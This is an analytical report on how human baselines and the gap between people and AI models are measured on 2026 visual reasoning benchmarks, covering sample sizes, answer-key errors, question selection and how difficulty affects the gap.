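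Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) compared models with children in *BabyVision*, a benchmark of basic visual skills such as following a line through a tangle or counting blocks in a stack. They tested 20 children at each of ages 3, 6, 10 and 12, and reported that Gemini 3 Pro Preview did better than the three-year-olds but trailed the six-year-olds by about 20 points.

The children answered a set of 20 questions in a 45-minute class period, while the 16 adults, all with at least a bachelor's degree, answered all 388. Each question is therefore worth five points in a child's score. If a model can solve half of all such questions, its score on 20 randomly chosen ones would vary with a standard deviation of about 11 points. The children also came from a single school, and Chen and colleagues caution that results may differ elsewhere. "Below a six-year-old" therefore describes a result on 20 questions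 and is weak evidence about a model's developmental age.

Which people to test depends on the claim. Someone who wants to know whether a model can replace a radiologist should compare it with radiologists. A claim that models lack a skill most people have requires a broad sample, which five experienced annotators don't provide.

### Testing people who helped build the benchmark

Benchmark developers often get the human score by testing people who already work on the project. This is cheap, and the participants understand the task. But the participants' own answers may have shaped the answer key, and the developers may have removed the questions on which people disagreed.

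EscherVerse shows how developers can reduce the first risk. *Vision-language models lag human performance on physical dynamics and intent reasoning* took its human scores from answers that the 11 annotators gave during construction, before they had seen the final key, one another's answers or any model's predictions. The team scored each annotator against a key built without that person's contribution. A senior reviewer settled any remaining disagreements.

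This prevents people from being marked against their own answers, but it does not make the annotators typical. They had all trained on the same guidelines, which covered the question formats and common mistakes, so they may have agreed partly because they had learned the same conventions. On the other hand, each annotator answered 8,000 questions, and fatigue may have lowered their scores. According to the paper, the human results come from records made while the benchmark was being built, not from a new study of human performance.

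The main finding holds despite these concerns, because the best model scored 27.6 points below the lowest-scoring annotator and 37.9 points below the highest. If the gap were five points, the choice of annotator to set the ceiling would matter a great deal.

Removing disputed items before testing can raise the human ceiling, even when the people tested are new to the benchmark. *Visual Spatial Reasoning* (2022), a benchmark of true-or-false statements about where objects are, reports a "human ceiling" of 95.4% from two additional annotators on 500 items. Before that test, the developers had dropped every item on which fewer than two-thirds of the validators agreed with the original label, about 14% of the collection. If people had matched the label on half of the dropped items, their score on the original collection would have been about 89%. Dropping disputed items improves the test, but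 the ceiling then applies only to questions selected for agreement.

A computer-generated answer key avoids the circularity. *MindTopo* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about connections and enclosures, creates its images with programs that also produce the answers, so the human test-takers had no influence on the key. Five annotators from a professional annotation company averaged 94.23% on its reasoning tasks, but they took the test on an earlier release of the benchmark, so their scores may not apply exactly to the current one. This approach works only where a program can determine the answer, which excludes most questions about real photographs.

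### How the answer key limits scores

Wrong answers in the key lower everyone's score and shrink the gap between people and models. Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions with four options each, and the key is wrong on ten of them. A person who is right 95% of the time earns 85.5 points on the 90 correctly keyed questions and about 0.2 on the other ten, where a mistake can happen to match the key. A model that is right 80% of the time earns 72 and about 0.7. Their scores are 85.7% and 72.7%, so the gap shrinks from 15 points to 13.

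The gap shrinks further if the model shares the answer key's mistakes. If it gives the keyed answer on five of the ten faulty questions, its score rises to 77% and the gap falls to 8.7 points, although the model is no better at the task. This could happen if its training data contained the same errors. Declerck and colleagues similarly argue that systems can pick up accidental patterns shared by the training and test questions, while people cannot.

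One example comes from a reading comprehension test that asks what causes changes in an object's motion. The answer key marks "Mass of the object" as true and "The object's mass" as false, so a person who understands the passage will lose a point.

How much disputed questions lower the human score depends on how answers are combined. Suppose that 20 of 100 questions have two defensible answers, and that 60% of people choose the keyed answer on each. Someone who answers all the other questions correctly scores 92% on average. A majority vote in a large enough group scores close to 100%, because most people choose the keyed answer on every disputed question. The vote measures how well the group reproduces the key, which differs from how well a person understands the images.

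Finding these errors requires checking the items, because a low human score alone could mean that the questions are hard, the answer key is wrong or the participants did not try.

### What authors should report

Declerck and colleagues recommend documenting human tests as carefully as model tests. They ask for:

- the number of people, how the researchers hired them, their cultural background, nationality, languages and expertise, and their hourly pay;
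- the training and instructions they received, and how many people answered each item;
- the pooling rule, such as averaging or majority vote;
- each person's individual answers.

They also advise researchers to train and motivate participants properly, since developers work hard to get the best results from models. People and models also often take different tests. On BoolQ, one of the SuperGLUE tasks, people answered only 100 questions, about 3% of the test set, and scored 89.0%, while the best model in the comparison scored 92.4%. With a sample that small, the human score has a margin of error of about 6 points either way, which is too wide to show that the model was better.

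*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities in AI models. Under this standard, developers should report the human sample and recruitment method, the performance statistics, how the researchers elicited people's performance, and any differences from the test given to the AI. Developers without a human baseline should explain why and offer another point of comparison. McCaslin and colleagues wrote the standard for reports on new AI models but think much of it would apply to other fields. They also note, citing work by Wei and colleagues, that some reports describe a model as "above human average" without defining the level of expertise.

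Studies often fall short of this advice. Kang and colleagues found that descriptions of human baselines varied so much that they recorded them as free text instead of sorting them into categories. Their audit covered details such as the number of participants, recruitment and setting, but had no separate field for how answers were combined. Reporting is also incomplete outside human baselines. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) reviewed 284 papers in which people judged long texts written by AI, and found that many omitted important details about who the judges were and what they measured.

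The individual answers are the most useful of these details because readers can use them to calculate the score under any rule for combining them. They also show which questions people disagreed on, a sign that the answer key may be wrong. Releasing them takes little work once the test is over, though researchers may first need to remove information that could identify participants.

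## How large the gap is on benchmarks of 2026

In 2026 the gap between humans and models depends heavily on which questions a benchmark contains, ranging from 85.5 points on one benchmark to less than zero on another. Chen and colleagues measured Gemini 3 Pro Preview at 49.7% on BabyVision, 44.4 points below adults, but they also cite a score of 92.8% for Gemini 3 Pro on MMMU, 4.2 points above the best human experts.

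### Five comparisons

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of the same name (HSS) with 522 questions about 288 images and 234 video clips. The questions require inferring things that the image or clip doesn't directly show. One asks which of the balloons on a field needs the most air to take off, and another asks who in a meeting is paying the least attention. Models answer in their own words, and a second model checks each answer against a list of required points written by people. The best of 25 models, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6%, while 20 people scored 93.1%.

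*An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) introduces ActiveVision, a set of 85 puzzles that people solve by looking back at the image many times. A solver might follow a rope through a tangle and list the labels it passes, or count the separate patches of grassland in an aerial photograph. A program drew each puzzle and recorded the answer, and an image generator then turned the drawing into a realistic scene. Three people averaged 96.1%. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved nine of the 85 puzzles and got every puzzle wrong in 11 of the 17 task types.

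The gap between adults and Gemini 3 Pro Preview varies a lot by question type on BabyVision, the 388-question benchmark of basic visual skills that Chen and colleagues also gave to children. On counting clusters, adults scored 88.9% and the model 66.7%. On "Find the Same", adults scored 80% and the model 14.7%.

Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2* has an AI agent draw an apartment's floor plan from about 20 photographs. The score measures how closely the rooms and doorways in the plan match the real ones, with 0 for a random plan and 1 for a perfect one. Gemini 4 Carbon and people both scored 0.586.

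The table lists these four comparisons and MMMU, the college-level benchmark, from the largest gap to the smallest. A negative gap means the model is ahead.

| Benchmark | Date | People | Human score | Best model in the comparison | Gap in points | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActiveVision | July 2026 | 3 | 96.1% | GPT-5.5, 10.6% | 85.5 | 23 |
| BabyVision | January 2026 | 16 adults | 94.1% | Gemini 3 Pro Preview, 49.7% | 44.4 | 8.5 |
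| HSS | October 2026 | 20 | 93.1% | GPT-6 Astra, 53.6% | 39.5 | 6.7 |
| Blueprint-Bench 2 | Late 2026 | Not given on the leaderboard | 0.586 | Gemini 4 Carbon, 0.586 | 0 | 1 |
| MMMU | January 2026 | 90 college seniors | 88.6% (best experts) | Gemini 3 Pro, 92.8% | −4.2 | 0.6 |

The ratio for Blueprint-Bench 2 compares how far people and the model fall short of a perfect score, because the benchmark does not measure accuracy. The date for MMMU is the date of the model's score; the students took the test in 2023.

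### How firm the human scores are

The human score on HSS is based on one answer per question, so it can't show how often two people would agree. Guo and colleagues report that people were right on 94.1% of the 459 tasks they felt sure about and 85.7% of the 63 they felt unsure about. In total, 486 of the 522 answers were correct, with about 26 answers per person.

Humans made 36 mistakes in 522 answers, so their true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 9.4%. Across that range, with GPT-6 Astra's score held fixed, the model makes between five and nine errors for each human error. The gap in percentage points is more stable than this ratio, lying within about 5 points of 39.5 after allowing for chance variation in both scores.

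Guo and colleagues say that people answer the questions intuitively, at a glance, but they give no response times and do not say whether people could enlarge the images or replay the videos. In HumanVQA, the viewing condition changed the human score by 14 points. If a stricter condition lowered the human score on HSS by as much, people would still be about 25 points ahead of GPT-6 Astra.

The paper also leaves open whether any of the 20 people had written or reviewed questions, which could have raised the human score.

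On ActiveVision, three people each answered all 85 puzzles at their own pace and solved 83, 82 and 80. Three people are a poor sample of the public, and a broader group might well score lower. But this hardly affects the comparison with GPT-5.5, which solved only nine puzzles. An average person would have to fail almost nine puzzles in ten to do as badly. The model's score is also imprecise, since nine successes out of 85 are compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from 6% to 19%.

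The human scores also help check the images. An image generator that redraws a tangle of ropes could easily join two ropes or drop a crossing, making the recorded answer wrong. People matched the recorded answers 96% of the time, so this can't have happened often.

### How scoring widens or narrows the gap

ActiveVision gives credit only for an exact match, so one mistake in a long sequence makes the whole answer wrong. If a puzzle takes ten steps, a solver who gets each step right 99.6% of the time will finish 96% of puzzles without a mistake, while one who gets each step right 80% of the time will finish 11%. The step count and per-step accuracies are invented, but the resulting whole-puzzle scores are close to those of people and GPT-5.5. A gap of 85 points on whole puzzles can therefore come from a gap of about 20 points on single steps. The whole-puzzle score is still the relevant one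 for someone who needs the final answer to be right.

HSS is less strict. An answer must meet every required point, but 71.5% of the questions have only one such point. The choice of judge also makes little difference. When Guo and colleagues had three models from different companies grade the same answers, GPT-6 Astra scored between 50.8% and 54.2%.

Guessing explains little of models' scores on HSS. Without the image or video, GPT-6 Astra scored 6.6%, and it answered only four of the 522 questions correctly on all three attempts. Most of its correct guesses were on questions with two possible answers, such as whether a rowing boat passed in front of or behind another boat. With 6.6% as the guessing rate, the chance-corrected gap is 0.42, slightly larger than the uncorrected gap of 39.5 points. On BabyVision, 135 of the 388 questions are multiple choice. If they all had four options, guessing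 would score about 9% overall, and the corrected gap would be 0.49.

Some reference answers in HSS are open to dispute. One question asks whether two more white books would fit on a library shelf, in front of a light blue book. The reference answer is yes, because pushing the leaning books upright would make enough room. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026), a post by one of the two companies behind the benchmark, reports that GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 all answered no on every attempt. A person might also answer no if they assumed that the other books could not be moved. Another question asks what caused a pile of debris, and the reference answer is that the image does not show the cause. GPT-6 Astra answered that an earthquake caused it, which the wording of the question invites.

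Questions with disputed answers can't account for much of the gap, because people were scored against the same answer key and matched it 93% of the time. These questions could matter more once a model reaches 85% or 90%, when a few dozen of them would determine whether it had caught up with people.

### Which models the scores describe

The two largest gaps come from models that developers have since replaced. HSS includes several generations of models, so its results give some idea of how much newer versions narrow the gap. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 46.6%, about 15 points more than GPT-6 Sol (31.2%), and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 44.6%, about 14 points more than Claude Opus 5 (30.5%).

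BabyVision's comparison dates from January 2026, and the newest models in it are Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5.2. The best-performing model on ActiveVision is GPT-5.5. The current gaps on both benchmarks are probably smaller than the table shows, but the HSS results cannot be used to estimate how much smaller. The HSS figure is more recent, but the 25 models it covers do not include Gemini 4 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

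The scores in the table also exclude agents that crop images or write their own image-processing code. The best results from such agents are 59.3% on a subset of HSS and 50.6% on ActiveVision, still far below human scores.

### Where the gap has closed

Gemini 3 Pro scores 92.8% on MMMU, 4.2 points above the best experts, 10.2 above the middle result and 16.6 above the worst. It makes about six errors for every ten that the best experts make.

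Newer models have results on MMMU-Pro, the revised version of MMMU. Artificial Analysis' *MMMU-Pro Benchmark* reports 89% for both GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon, and 88% for Gemini 4 Argon. These scores are close to Claude Fable 5.1's on Vals AI's version of the test and to the experts' 88.6% on the original MMMU. Because the revision was meant to be harder, models that match the experts' score probably outperform them by more than the difference in scores.

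This lead is weak evidence that models see better than students do. MMMU also tests college-level knowledge, and a model can store far more of it than a student can look up during a test. Some questions can be answered without the image, and Chen and colleagues cite an earlier finding that models could reach 42.9% that way. BabyVision, by contrast, excludes images that contain a lot of text or require cultural knowledge. That difference probably explains much of the contrast between Gemini 3 Pro's two results.

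Blueprint-Bench 2 requires little specialist knowledge, so its tie is better evidence about spatial ability. Half of the score depends on which rooms the plan connects. The rest depends on the number of doors in each room, the overall density of connections, the total numbers of rooms and doors, and orientation. The scoring allows for rotated and mirrored plans, so an agent that reverses left and right throughout can still score well.

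But the tie is uncertain, because people drew plans for only 12 apartments and the models for 50. If human scores varied between apartments with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average over 12 would have a margin of error of about 0.11. Gemini 4 Argon at 0.544, Claude Opus 5.5 at 0.512 and GPT-6 Astra at 0.497 would all fall within that margin of the human average. The 12 apartments may also have been easier or harder than the other 38. Andon Labs could settle this by publishing the models' scores on the same 12.

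The agents also have a notepad, where they record lessons from one apartment to use in the next. They have 50 apartments in which to improve, while a person has only 12. The benchmark therefore compares agents with people who have had less practice, though it may still be a fair test of what an agent can do.

A human score of 0.586 is also a poor ceiling because it is about 41% below the score of a perfect plan. A model can beat it and still draw floor plans that people would not want to use. On ActiveVision, by contrast, a model that matched people would make almost no errors.

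### Benchmarks built from model failures

Some developers choose questions because models get them wrong. This produces a gap even when models are nearly as good as people on the questions the developers started with.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 questions. A model always answers 800 of them correctly and gets each of the other 200 right half the time, so it scores 90% on average. People score 95% on both groups, so the gap is 5 points. The developer runs the model once and keeps only the questions it misses, about 100. On a second run, the model gets about half of those right, while people still score 95%. The gap is now about 45 points, although neither the people nor the model has changed.

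The selection also distorts comparisons between models. If a second model also scored 90% on the full set but made mistakes unrelated to the first model's, it would score about 90% on the 100 remaining questions. It would look 40 points better than the first model, even though the two are equally able. In practice, models share many mistakes, so the distortion is usually smaller.

Developers can also use failures to decide which kinds of question to write. For *PerceptionBench*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2026) examined leading models' wrong answers on 42 existing benchmarks and looked for the first error in each. They sorted these errors into types and used them to derive ten perceptual abilities, including counting, judging depth and recognizing fine detail. They then wrote 3,000 new questions, each meant to test one ability. None of 16 leading models reached 60%.

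Because the questions were new, models could in principle have answered them well, so low scores were not guaranteed as they are in the example above. But a skill that models had already mastered would have produced few errors on the 42 benchmarks, and so had little chance of becoming one of the ten abilities. The average over the ten therefore probably understates how well models perceive images in general.

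PerceptionBench also can't be used to measure the human–model gap, because Lin and colleagues give no human score in their summary of the results and the leaderboard figures in *Learning to Look Beyond Screens* (2026) cover only models. Even the adults who took BabyVision scored only 80% on one type of question, so it is risky to assume that people would score close to 100% on PerceptionBench and infer a gap of 40 points or more.

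*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) kept only questions that three people had independently answered correctly, then removed those that models had already mastered. Of the eight models tested on the remaining 2,876 questions, GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65.6%.

HumanSightBench has no overall human score either, because Su and colleagues included a question only if people could answer it. A human score of 100% would reflect that selection rule, as ARC-AGI-2's panel score does. A new group of people would probably score lower, because there is still a 51% chance that three people will all correctly answer a question that only 80% of people can. The people could also zoom in on the original images, while some models received resized versions.

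The 65.6% is an upper limit on GPT-6 Astra's single-try accuracy, because each model had three tries at every question and received credit if any of them was right. A model with an independent 30% chance of success on each try would score 65.7% under this rule. GPT-6 Astra's single-try accuracy is probably well above 30%, since models often repeat the same answer. HSS scores models by their average over single attempts, so GPT-6 Astra's scores on the two benchmarks do not show that HSS is harder.

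### What these benchmarks can and cannot measure

Su and colleagues acknowledge that their selection has this effect. They say the scores are diagnostic of the questions they kept and do not estimate how often models make mistakes in everyday use.

Filtering out easy questions is reasonable for diagnosis, because a question that every model answers correctly can't show where models differ or what they still need to learn. On HumanSightBench, GPT-6 Astra solved 83.4% of the questions on fine-grained discrimination but only 27.5% of those on counting. On PerceptionBench, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.7% on locating objects and 55.5% on judging depth. A developer can use such differences to decide what training data to collect, then test later models on the same questions. Comparisons between categories still need some caution, because a filter may have removed more of the easy questions from one category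 than from another.

The overall scores don't show how often a model will misread an ordinary photograph. They also don't show the average gap between people and models on visual questions, because the measured gap depends on which questions the developers removed. For the same reason, a lower score on one filtered benchmark than on another does not show that models are worse at the skill it tests. Estimating everyday error rates would require a random sample of the images and questions people give to models, with human scores on the same sample.

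The three large gaps in the table did not come from removing questions that models could answer. People wrote 3,466 questions for HSS, and three rounds of human review cut them to 522. The first round rejected two-thirds, mostly because the answer was plainly visible in the image or because people might disagree about it. BabyVision expanded about 100 example images, many modelled on children's textbooks and vision tests, into about 4,000 candidates and kept only questions on which two experts agreed. ActiveVision uses five puzzles from each of its 17 generators.

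Dropping disputed questions may still have raised the human scores. The developers also chose their topics with models' weaknesses in mind. Zhang and colleagues designed puzzles that nobody could solve from a short description of the image, because they suspected that models depend on such descriptions. Researchers probably also give less attention to benchmarks on which models do well. The large gaps are therefore good evidence about particular kinds of question, but not about how models compare with people on visual questions in general.

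Gemini 3.8 Flash was 12.5 points ahead of people under guided search on HumanVQA, which drew its questions at random from older benchmarks. On HSS it scored 41.6%, 51.5 points behind people. HumanVQA's viewing conditions and two-option format probably account for part of this 64-point difference. The rest presumably comes from the questions, since HSS leaves out those that could be answered by looking more closely at the image.

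## What happens to the gap as questions get harder

HumanVQA and HSS differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to show how the gap depends on difficulty. Benchmarks with questions sorted by difficulty are more useful. Some make a single task gradually harder, for example by adding objects to an image or moves to a puzzle. Others sort different tasks into levels that run roughly from perception through integration to reasoning.

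The gap usually widens when a single task gets harder, because models lose accuracy faster than people do. When the higher levels instead test a different kind of task, the gap sometimes shrinks, and some models score better on reasoning than on recognizing what is in the picture.

### Why a gap can widen and then shrink

Suppose a person gets each step of a puzzle right 99% of the time and a model 90% of the time. If mistakes on different steps are independent and any mistake makes the answer wrong, the chance of solving a puzzle with *n* steps is 0.99ⁿ for the person and 0.90ⁿ for the model.

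| Steps | Person | Model | Gap in points | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 90.0% | 9 | 10 |
| 5 | 95.1% | 59.0% | 36 | 8.4 |
| 20 | 81.8% | 12.2% | 70 | 4.8 |
| 100 | 36.6% | 0.003% | 37 | 1.6 |

The gap peaks at 71 points for puzzles of about 25 steps. It then narrows, because the model's accuracy is already close to zero while the person's keeps falling. For any two success rates per step, *p* for the person and a lower *q* for the model, the gap peaks at *n* = ln(ln *q* / ln *p*) / ln(*p* / *q*) steps.

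Each solver's skill at a single step stays the same throughout the table. A widening gap is weak evidence that models have special trouble with complex problems, because a small, constant weakness produces the same pattern. The ratio of error rates falls throughout, so someone using that measure would conclude that the model was catching up.

The gap peaks earlier and lower when people make more mistakes. If the person got each step right 95% of the time, the gap would peak at only 26 points, at about 13 steps. If questions had four answer options and both the person and the model guessed at random after every failure, each gap in the table would shrink by a quarter, but the peak would stay at 25 steps.

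In real puzzles, steps differ in difficulty, and a careful solver can catch a mistake and go back. But the example still shows why a benchmark's range of difficulty matters. For the same two solvers, a benchmark with puzzles of one to 20 steps would show the gap widening as puzzles get longer, while one with puzzles of 25 to 100 steps would show it narrowing.

### Making a visual task harder

*Do You See Me* (Kanade and Ganu, 2025) uses programs to draw test images and control how hard they are. It has 2,612 questions in seven types of task, five of which come in both flat drawings and realistic 3D scenes. In one task, the solver reads letters made of small blocks, and the program can add letters, lower the contrast or change the blocks' spacing. In another, called form constancy, the solver picks which of four groups of shapes exactly matches a target. The other three groups have been slightly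 rotated, resized or otherwise altered.

Seven people answered two randomly chosen questions for each combination of settings and rated each question as easy, moderate or hard. They averaged 96.5%. In the conference version of *Do You See Me* (Kanade and Ganu, 2026), 15 people averaged 95.8%. According to its abstract, the top models average below 50%, but in its results table Gemini 2.0 Flash scores 56.0% on the 2D tasks and 53.1% on the 3D tasks. The mean of those two scores is about 41 points below the 15 people's average.

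The gap was wider on questions that people rated harder. On form constancy, the commercial models as a group trailed people by 12 points on the questions people found easy and by 45 points on the hard ones. People scored 98.1% on this task overall, so the gap widened almost entirely because the models' accuracy fell. On the letter task, models failed completely at moderate difficulty and above, while people remained accurate. When Kanade and Ganu sorted the questions by the program's settings instead of people's ratings, the models' accuracy again fell, to almost zero at the hardest settings.

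Part of this pattern comes from how the researchers chose the settings. They set the limits for each task by checking where GPT-4o began to fail often, so the hardest questions are hard for models by design. If they had increased the difficulty until people began to fail, the gap might have peaked and then narrowed, as in the step example. The result still shows that changes that make these models fail barely affect people, but it does not show that the gap would keep growing beyond the range tested.

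The gap also varies widely within the perception tier, where no question requires reasoning. In the 2026 results, the best model at counting coloured 3D shapes was GPT-4o, which scored 96.7%, compared with 96.1% for people. The best at reading letters built out of 3D objects was OpenAI's o3, which scored 22.6%, compared with 99.6% for people. The gap therefore ranges from slightly below zero to 77 points, so a benchmark's average for perception depends heavily on which of these tasks it includes.

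### Adding moves to a puzzle

Zeller, Wiedemer and colleagues (2026), in *MENTISOCULI*, graded difficulty by the number of steps in the shortest solution, from one at Level 1 to five at Level 5. Their benchmark has five kinds of puzzle:

- Form Board: choose the pieces that fill an outline without gaps or overlaps.
- Hinge Folding: work out how far to turn each joint in a chain of shapes to match an outline.
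- Paper Fold: predict where the holes will be when a folded, punched sheet is opened.
- Rush Hour: move cars out of the way so that a red car can leave a crowded car park.
- Sliding Puzzle: slide the tiles of a scrambled picture back into place.

Accuracy fell as the number of steps rose, and by Level 5 every model was at or below chance. Gemini 3 did best overall. The other models could not reliably beat chance even at Level 1, except on Form Board. When a model scores near chance on one-step puzzles, its accuracy can't fall much further, so its results are almost no evidence of how it handles longer ones.

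A score below chance on Rush Hour or the Sliding Puzzle doesn't mean that a model was systematically choosing the wrong moves. Zeller and colleagues define chance for these puzzles as the probability that a random sequence of six moves reaches the goal at any point. Models often stopped after fewer moves, which gave them fewer opportunities to reach the goal by luck.

The human comparison covers only Rush Hour. Five PhD students, two of whom co-wrote the paper, solved more than 60% of the puzzles at Level 5. If the five moves were equally hard and independent, that would correspond to about 90% success per move. The gap clearly widened for a version of Qwen2.5-VL that the team had trained on Rush Hour. This model, the strongest system at the lower levels, came close to human accuracy at Level 2 but fell almost to chance at Level 5.

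These students are probably better at such puzzles than most people, and the two authors knew the task in advance. But all five were told to answer as quickly as possible, which may have made them somewhat less accurate. Zeller and colleagues wanted to estimate top human performance, and the sample is reasonable for that purpose, but it can't show how well the average person would do.

The comparison also depends on time. If people's answers count only when they are correct and given within a time limit, Gemini 3's score falls between people's scores at 5 seconds and at 10 seconds. This probably underestimates how well people would do under a real deadline, because they would hurry or guess rather than leave a puzzle unfinished. People took longer over harder puzzles, while Gemini 3 wrote no more reasoning text at Level 5 than at Level 3.

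Each level of each puzzle has only 30 examples, so when scores are near 50%, two levels must differ by about 25 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The overall decline from Level 1 to Level 5 is easy to see even in such a small sample, but a small rise or fall between neighbouring levels could easily be due to chance.

Rush Hour is hard for models mainly when it is shown as a picture. When Zeller and colleagues replaced the picture with a written list of the vehicles' positions and sizes, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 did about as well as people did with the picture. The number of moves needed to solve a puzzle therefore doesn't explain the gap by itself.

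### From recognizing symbols to reasoning with them

*Cognitive Mismatch in Multimodal Large Language Models for Discrete Symbol Understanding* (Li, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) varies difficulty by changing the kind of task. Its benchmark has 13,148 questions about Chinese characters, emoji, mathematics, physics and chemistry, sorted into three levels. In chemistry, for example, the solver identifies atoms and bonds in a diagram at Level 1, classifies and balances reactions at Level 2, and corrects faulty diagrams or predicts the products of a reaction at Level 3. The levels roughly match perception, integration and reasoning, although Level 2 also involves a good deal of reasoning.

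Five people with at least a master's degree answered a sample of 1,000 questions, with 253 from Level 1, 439 from Level 2 and 308 from Level 3. Their accuracy fell steadily from Level 1, where they were close to perfect in language and chemistry, to Level 3. Li and colleagues chart the human scores but do not list the percentages in their discussion, so the exact gap at each level is hard to state.

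Many models, by contrast, scored as high or higher on average at Level 2 than at Level 1. Li and colleagues call this the "recognition-reasoning inversion". They argue that models often rely on learned patterns in language and standard problems instead of processing the picture in detail.

The individual results are more mixed than that name suggests. The table gives examples from four of the five subjects. A dash means the paper's discussion gives no figure for that model and level.

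| Subject | Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji | GPT-4o | 55.8 (F1) | 35.2 (F1) | 3.3% and 5.0% on two tasks |
| Physics | GPT-4o | 14.1% | About 15% | – |
| Mathematics | GPT-4o | 26.3% on one task | – | 77.7% on one task |
| Chemistry | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.4% | – | 86.7% on one task |

The F1 score penalizes both wrong answers and missed ones. On emoji, GPT-4o did worse at each successive level, as people did, though Level 3 also switched from English phrases to Chinese idioms. In physics, its score hardly changed between the first two levels. Only the mathematics and chemistry rows show an inversion, and each row's Level 3 figure comes from a single task on which the models did well. On a different Level 3 task, correcting faulty mechanics diagrams, most models failed almost completely.

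Models did worst on Chinese characters. At Level 1, the task was to find handwritten characters that do not exist, such as one with a missing stroke. Most models had F1 scores below 2 out of 100. They often replaced the faulty character with the nearest real one, which removed the mistake they were supposed to find. At Level 3, the task was to correct such mistakes, and only two models gave exactly the right correction for more than 10% of them. Scores were poor throughout, so a small rise from one level to the next is weak evidence about reasoning.

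The scoring also changes between levels. For characters, Levels 1 and 2 use F1, while Level 3 requires an exact correction. An F1 score of 5 does not represent the same ability as a 5 for exact correction, and averaging these scores with accuracy scores from the sciences makes the overall trend hard to interpret.

Some Level 1 questions also require more than perception. Chemists usually leave most hydrogen atoms out of structural diagrams, so the solver has to infer how many there are. In one example, a ring of six carbon atoms with a nitro group attached has five hydrogens. Models answered six because they used the memorized formula of the plain ring and didn't subtract the hydrogen that the nitro group replaces. Low scores on such questions may therefore reflect weak reasoning as well as weak vision.

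### From matching patches to combining rules

*VisRes Bench* (Malagurski Törtei, Dahou and colleagues, 2025) uses the same answer format at every level, which makes the levels easier to compare. Each question has four pictures as options. At Level 1, the solver finds the patch that fills a hole in a photograph, or the full version of a scene that is 50% or 80% covered. At Level 2, the solver completes a three-by-three grid of photographs that follows a rule about colour, number or orientation. For instance, the photographs in each row may show one, two and three objects. At Level 3, several of these properties vary at once.

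Five people each answered 200 Level 1 questions and averaged 90.4%. They answered none from Levels 2 and 3, so those levels have no human score. Gemini 2.5 had the highest model scores at Level 1 (33.3%) and Level 2 (62.3%), and GPT-5 had the highest at Level 3 (34.4%).

The gap must be smaller at Level 2 than at Level 1, because people were 57.1 points ahead at Level 1 and even a perfect human score at Level 2 would put them only 37.7 points ahead. The human score for Level 3 is missing, and the gap there would be larger than at Level 1 only if people scored above 91.5%.

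The low scores at Level 1 partly reflect how the wrong answer options were chosen. For the patch questions, Malagurski Törtei and colleagues used an image-recognition model to find the three patches most similar to the correct one. Patches that one such model rates as similar may also be difficult for the tested models to distinguish, which would make the questions harder for them than for people. Randomly chosen patches would probably produce a smaller gap.

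GPT-5's results also cast some doubt on the order of the levels. In the main comparison, it scored 31.1%, 49.8% and 34.4% on Levels 1 to 3. In a separate experiment on image size, it scored 45.2%, 42.8% and 31.6% with the smallest images and 56.5%, 49.0% and 40.1% with the largest. At both sizes, its scores fell from each level to the next, as people's scores did on the symbol benchmark. Its Level 1 score was 14 points higher with the smallest images than in the main comparison, which suggests that the two experiments used different questions or settings. Whether GPT-5 scores lower on Level 1 or Level 2 may therefore depend on details unrelated to reasoning.

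The property involved mattered more than the level. Gemini 2.5 completed 97.0% of the grids when all three pictures in a row had the same colour, but only 26.5%, close to chance, when they had the same orientation, although the rule is equally simple. When GPT-5 only had to name a property of the object in a single picture, it was right 97.6% of the time for colour and 49.6% for orientation.

Separating the tasks that involve orientation shows more clearly what happens when the solver has to combine rules. The averages below are for Gemini 2.5 and weight each task equally.

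| Tasks | Level 2, one property | Level 3, several properties | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation involved | 30.5% | 27.7% | −2.8 |
| Orientation not involved | 72.6% | 39.8% | −32.8 |

On tasks involving orientation, the model already scored close to chance at Level 2, so its score could hardly fall. On the remaining tasks, its score fell by about 33 points when it had to combine several properties. If people's scores fell by less, the gap widened. This is the best evidence from VisRes Bench that more demanding reasoning widens the gap, but confirming this would require human scores at both levels.

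### Scores by tier

The next table compares these results. Where there is no exact human score, the last column gives a limit on the gap instead. "At most" marks an upper limit, which is 100% minus the model's score. The Rush Hour row gives a lower limit, because people scored over 60% and no model beat chance. "Mixed" means a task combines integration with reasoning.

| Benchmark | Tier | Human score | Best model | Gap in points |
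|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do You See Me, 2D | Perception | 94.2% | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 56.0% | 38.2 |
| Do You See Me, 3D | Perception | 97.5% | GPT-4o, 55.2% | 42.3 |
| VisRes Bench, Level 1 | Perception | 90.4% | Gemini 2.5, 33.3% | 57.1 |
| VisRes Bench, Level 2 | Mixed | None | Gemini 2.5, 62.3% | At most 37.7 |
| VisRes Bench, Level 3 | Mixed | None | GPT-5, 34.4% | At most 65.6 |
| Li and colleagues, chemistry Level 1 | Perception | Near 100% | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 39.4% | At most 60.6 |
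| Li and colleagues, predicting reaction products | Reasoning | Not listed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 86.7% | At most 13.3 |
| MentisOculi, Rush Hour Level 5 | Reasoning | Over 60% | At or below chance | More than 60 minus the chance score |

The newest models in these studies are Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1, from late 2025, so the gaps in the table are probably larger than those for the best models at the end of 2026. The pattern across tiers could also have changed if newer models improved more at some kinds of task than others.

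### Does the gap grow with reasoning difficulty?

The claim that the gap widens as questions get harder holds best when researchers change only one thing about a task. The gap was wider on form constancy for questions that people rated harder, and it widened on Rush Hour between Levels 2 and 5 for the specially trained model. It probably also widened on VisRes Bench when several properties varied at once.

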